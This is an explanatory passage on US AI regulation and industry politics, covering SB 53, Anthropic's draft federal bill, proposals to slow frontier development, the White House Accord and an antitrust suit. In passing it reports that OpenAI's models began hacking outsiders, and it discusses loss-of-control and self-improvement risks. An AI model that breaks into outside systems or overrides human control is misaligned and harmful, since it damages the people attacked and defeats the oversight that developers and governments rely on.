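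Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, a few weeks before it became law. OpenAI had asked Newsom to count developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with the federal government. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill, which lost safety and liability provisions.

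Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had played a key role in SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Outsiders can't easily measure that role. A California Legislature analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors, including Encode, where Calvin works. Anthropic's support probably still helped, because when one frontier developer backs a bill, it is harder for the others to argue that nobody could comply.

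The companies and their executives have also spent money on politics. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Brockman also helped fund Leading the Future, which campaigns against strict state AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, which is more than it needed to spend just to look responsible.

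By June 2026 Amodei thought publishing safety information was no longer enough. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft. Independent testers would check them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. The June export order showed that such a power could cost Anthropic a great deal, although that order lacked the clear standards and protections against arbitrary decisions that Amodei wanted.

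### The leaked draft bill

A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz judged it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, another federal proposal. The leaked bill would have overridden so much state law that he didn't think it was clearly better than passing nothing.

Calvin objected mainly that some of the draft's wording seemed designed to stop states from blocking dangerous models, and that the federal government would have had to meet a very high standard to block one itself. Developers could have ended up with less to fear from either level of government. Calvin acknowledged that the draft also contained good provisions.

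A company can have honest reasons for wanting one national law. Fifty states could impose conflicting tests, and staff who had to write fifty reports would have less time to investigate models. But in 2025 Anthropic had publicly fought an attempt to override state AI laws without replacing them with a federal law, so its critics had expected better of it. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

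His November essay was much closer to their position. He wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agreed on both points. The change suggests that public criticism can influence Anthropic too, although the next bill it supports will be better evidence than an essay.

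### Do such rules protect the leaders?

SB 53 does little to support critics' long-standing accusation that Anthropic seeks regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit it and burden its competitors. A company with the revenue Anthropic had in 2024, $386 million, would be exempt from the law's main duties today. Writing a framework and a report also costs a large developer very little.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The better-supported view is that these laws turn existing good practice into a general requirement, binding xAI and Meta as well as companies that publicly emphasize safety.

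The accusation is more serious for laws that slow AI development. Suppose the leading company is four months ahead of its nearest rival, and a law halves the speed at which everyone improves. The rival then needs eight months to reach the leader's present level, so the leader has twice as long to sell the better product. The law benefits the leader even if its staff support it for sincere reasons.

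Karpf objects to letting the leading AI company decide how fast the whole industry should develop AI. That is a good reason for a government to decide instead, but not a reason to reject a limit altogether, since a rule that protects the market leader can also protect the public. Legislators could reduce the leader's advantage by exempting developers whose models are far less capable and by making the leader meet the strictest requirements first.

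Requiring embedded evaluators would also burden newcomers more than leading companies, unless a common fund paid for the evaluators or the requirement grew with a model's abilities.

### Proposals to slow down together

In a July 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one company from slowing down alone. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, so the petition had input from management as well as staff.

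Amodei's September essay set out three steps. First, companies would let in embedded evaluators. Second, democratic countries and their developers would agree on common standards and limits on speed. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, explaining that the others required cooperation across the whole industry and then between countries worldwide.

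He also said he had dismissed a pause in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn much from them. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

In November he outlined a law with five parts, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

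- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as releases.
- Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, for example through a waiting period before a much more capable model could help to build its successors.
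- The law would also limit how fast AI abilities advance across the industry.

The last two would change the two firms' choice the most, because a company that kept to the limit would no longer lose its place to one that ignored it. They would also be the hardest to write. Measuring how fast an entire industry's abilities are growing is much harder than checking whether a developer waited 14 days. A developer could also train several models that each fell just short of the definition of "much more capable".

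An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei wants to hold them back with controls on chips, blocks on their use of foreign data centres, better protection against theft and a crackdown on distillation. He wrote that a single defecting company can put the public at risk even if all the others are careful. If the measures against Chinese developers fail, the same argument applies to countries.

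### Can no company slow down alone?

Anthropic's prospectus shows that the company would find it hard to act on these ideas alone. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, using AI to build better AI, and the company will lose to its rivals without it. Amodei wants the law to limit recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's investors could accept such a limit much more easily if it also applied to OpenAI and Google.

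The companies overstate the case, though, if they mean that none of them can slow down at all. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic put off its next training run by at least six weeks. Neither has collapsed, although Anthropic's delay is too recent to know its full effect on the business. No leading developer has tried to hold back alone for a year, the shortest period that Amodei thinks might greatly reduce the risk, and these short delays are little evidence of whether one would.

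Long delays are the clearest limit on the race to the top. Companies have copied safety frameworks and begun to copy embedded evaluators, both of which take them little time. Anthropic hasn't set an example of long delays for its rivals to follow, and is instead asking governments to make all companies act together.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

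1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and tries to ensure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outsider assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

As written, the accord is more demanding than SB 53, which doesn't require outside evaluators. It also includes xAI and Meta, which scored well below the three leaders on safety. But it creates no legal requirements, so a company that breaks it faces only embarrassment. Trump called it morally binding and told the companies to police themselves.

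Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, praised the companies for accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On the same day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders. The accord's internal controls are of little use if managers can ignore them, so the outside evaluator and the board committee matter most.

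### The antitrust suit

Companies that try to agree on a slowdown also face a legal risk. On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

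American antitrust law generally lets a company independently copy a rival's decision, but restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they offer. Anthropic can therefore delay a model and hope that OpenAI does the same. If the two companies promised each other to delay, they might break the law, even though the two firms in the example need a mutual promise. The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, and similar public statements are weak evidence of one.

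Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. Under any waiver, rivals who meet to agree on a safe pace could also use the meeting to protect their profits. A law that set the pace would avoid much of this risk, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors.

Such a law may not come soon. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. In a September poll reported by The Straits Times, 55% of respondents said slowing AI development would be good. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Congress would then need two-thirds of the votes in both houses to override the veto.
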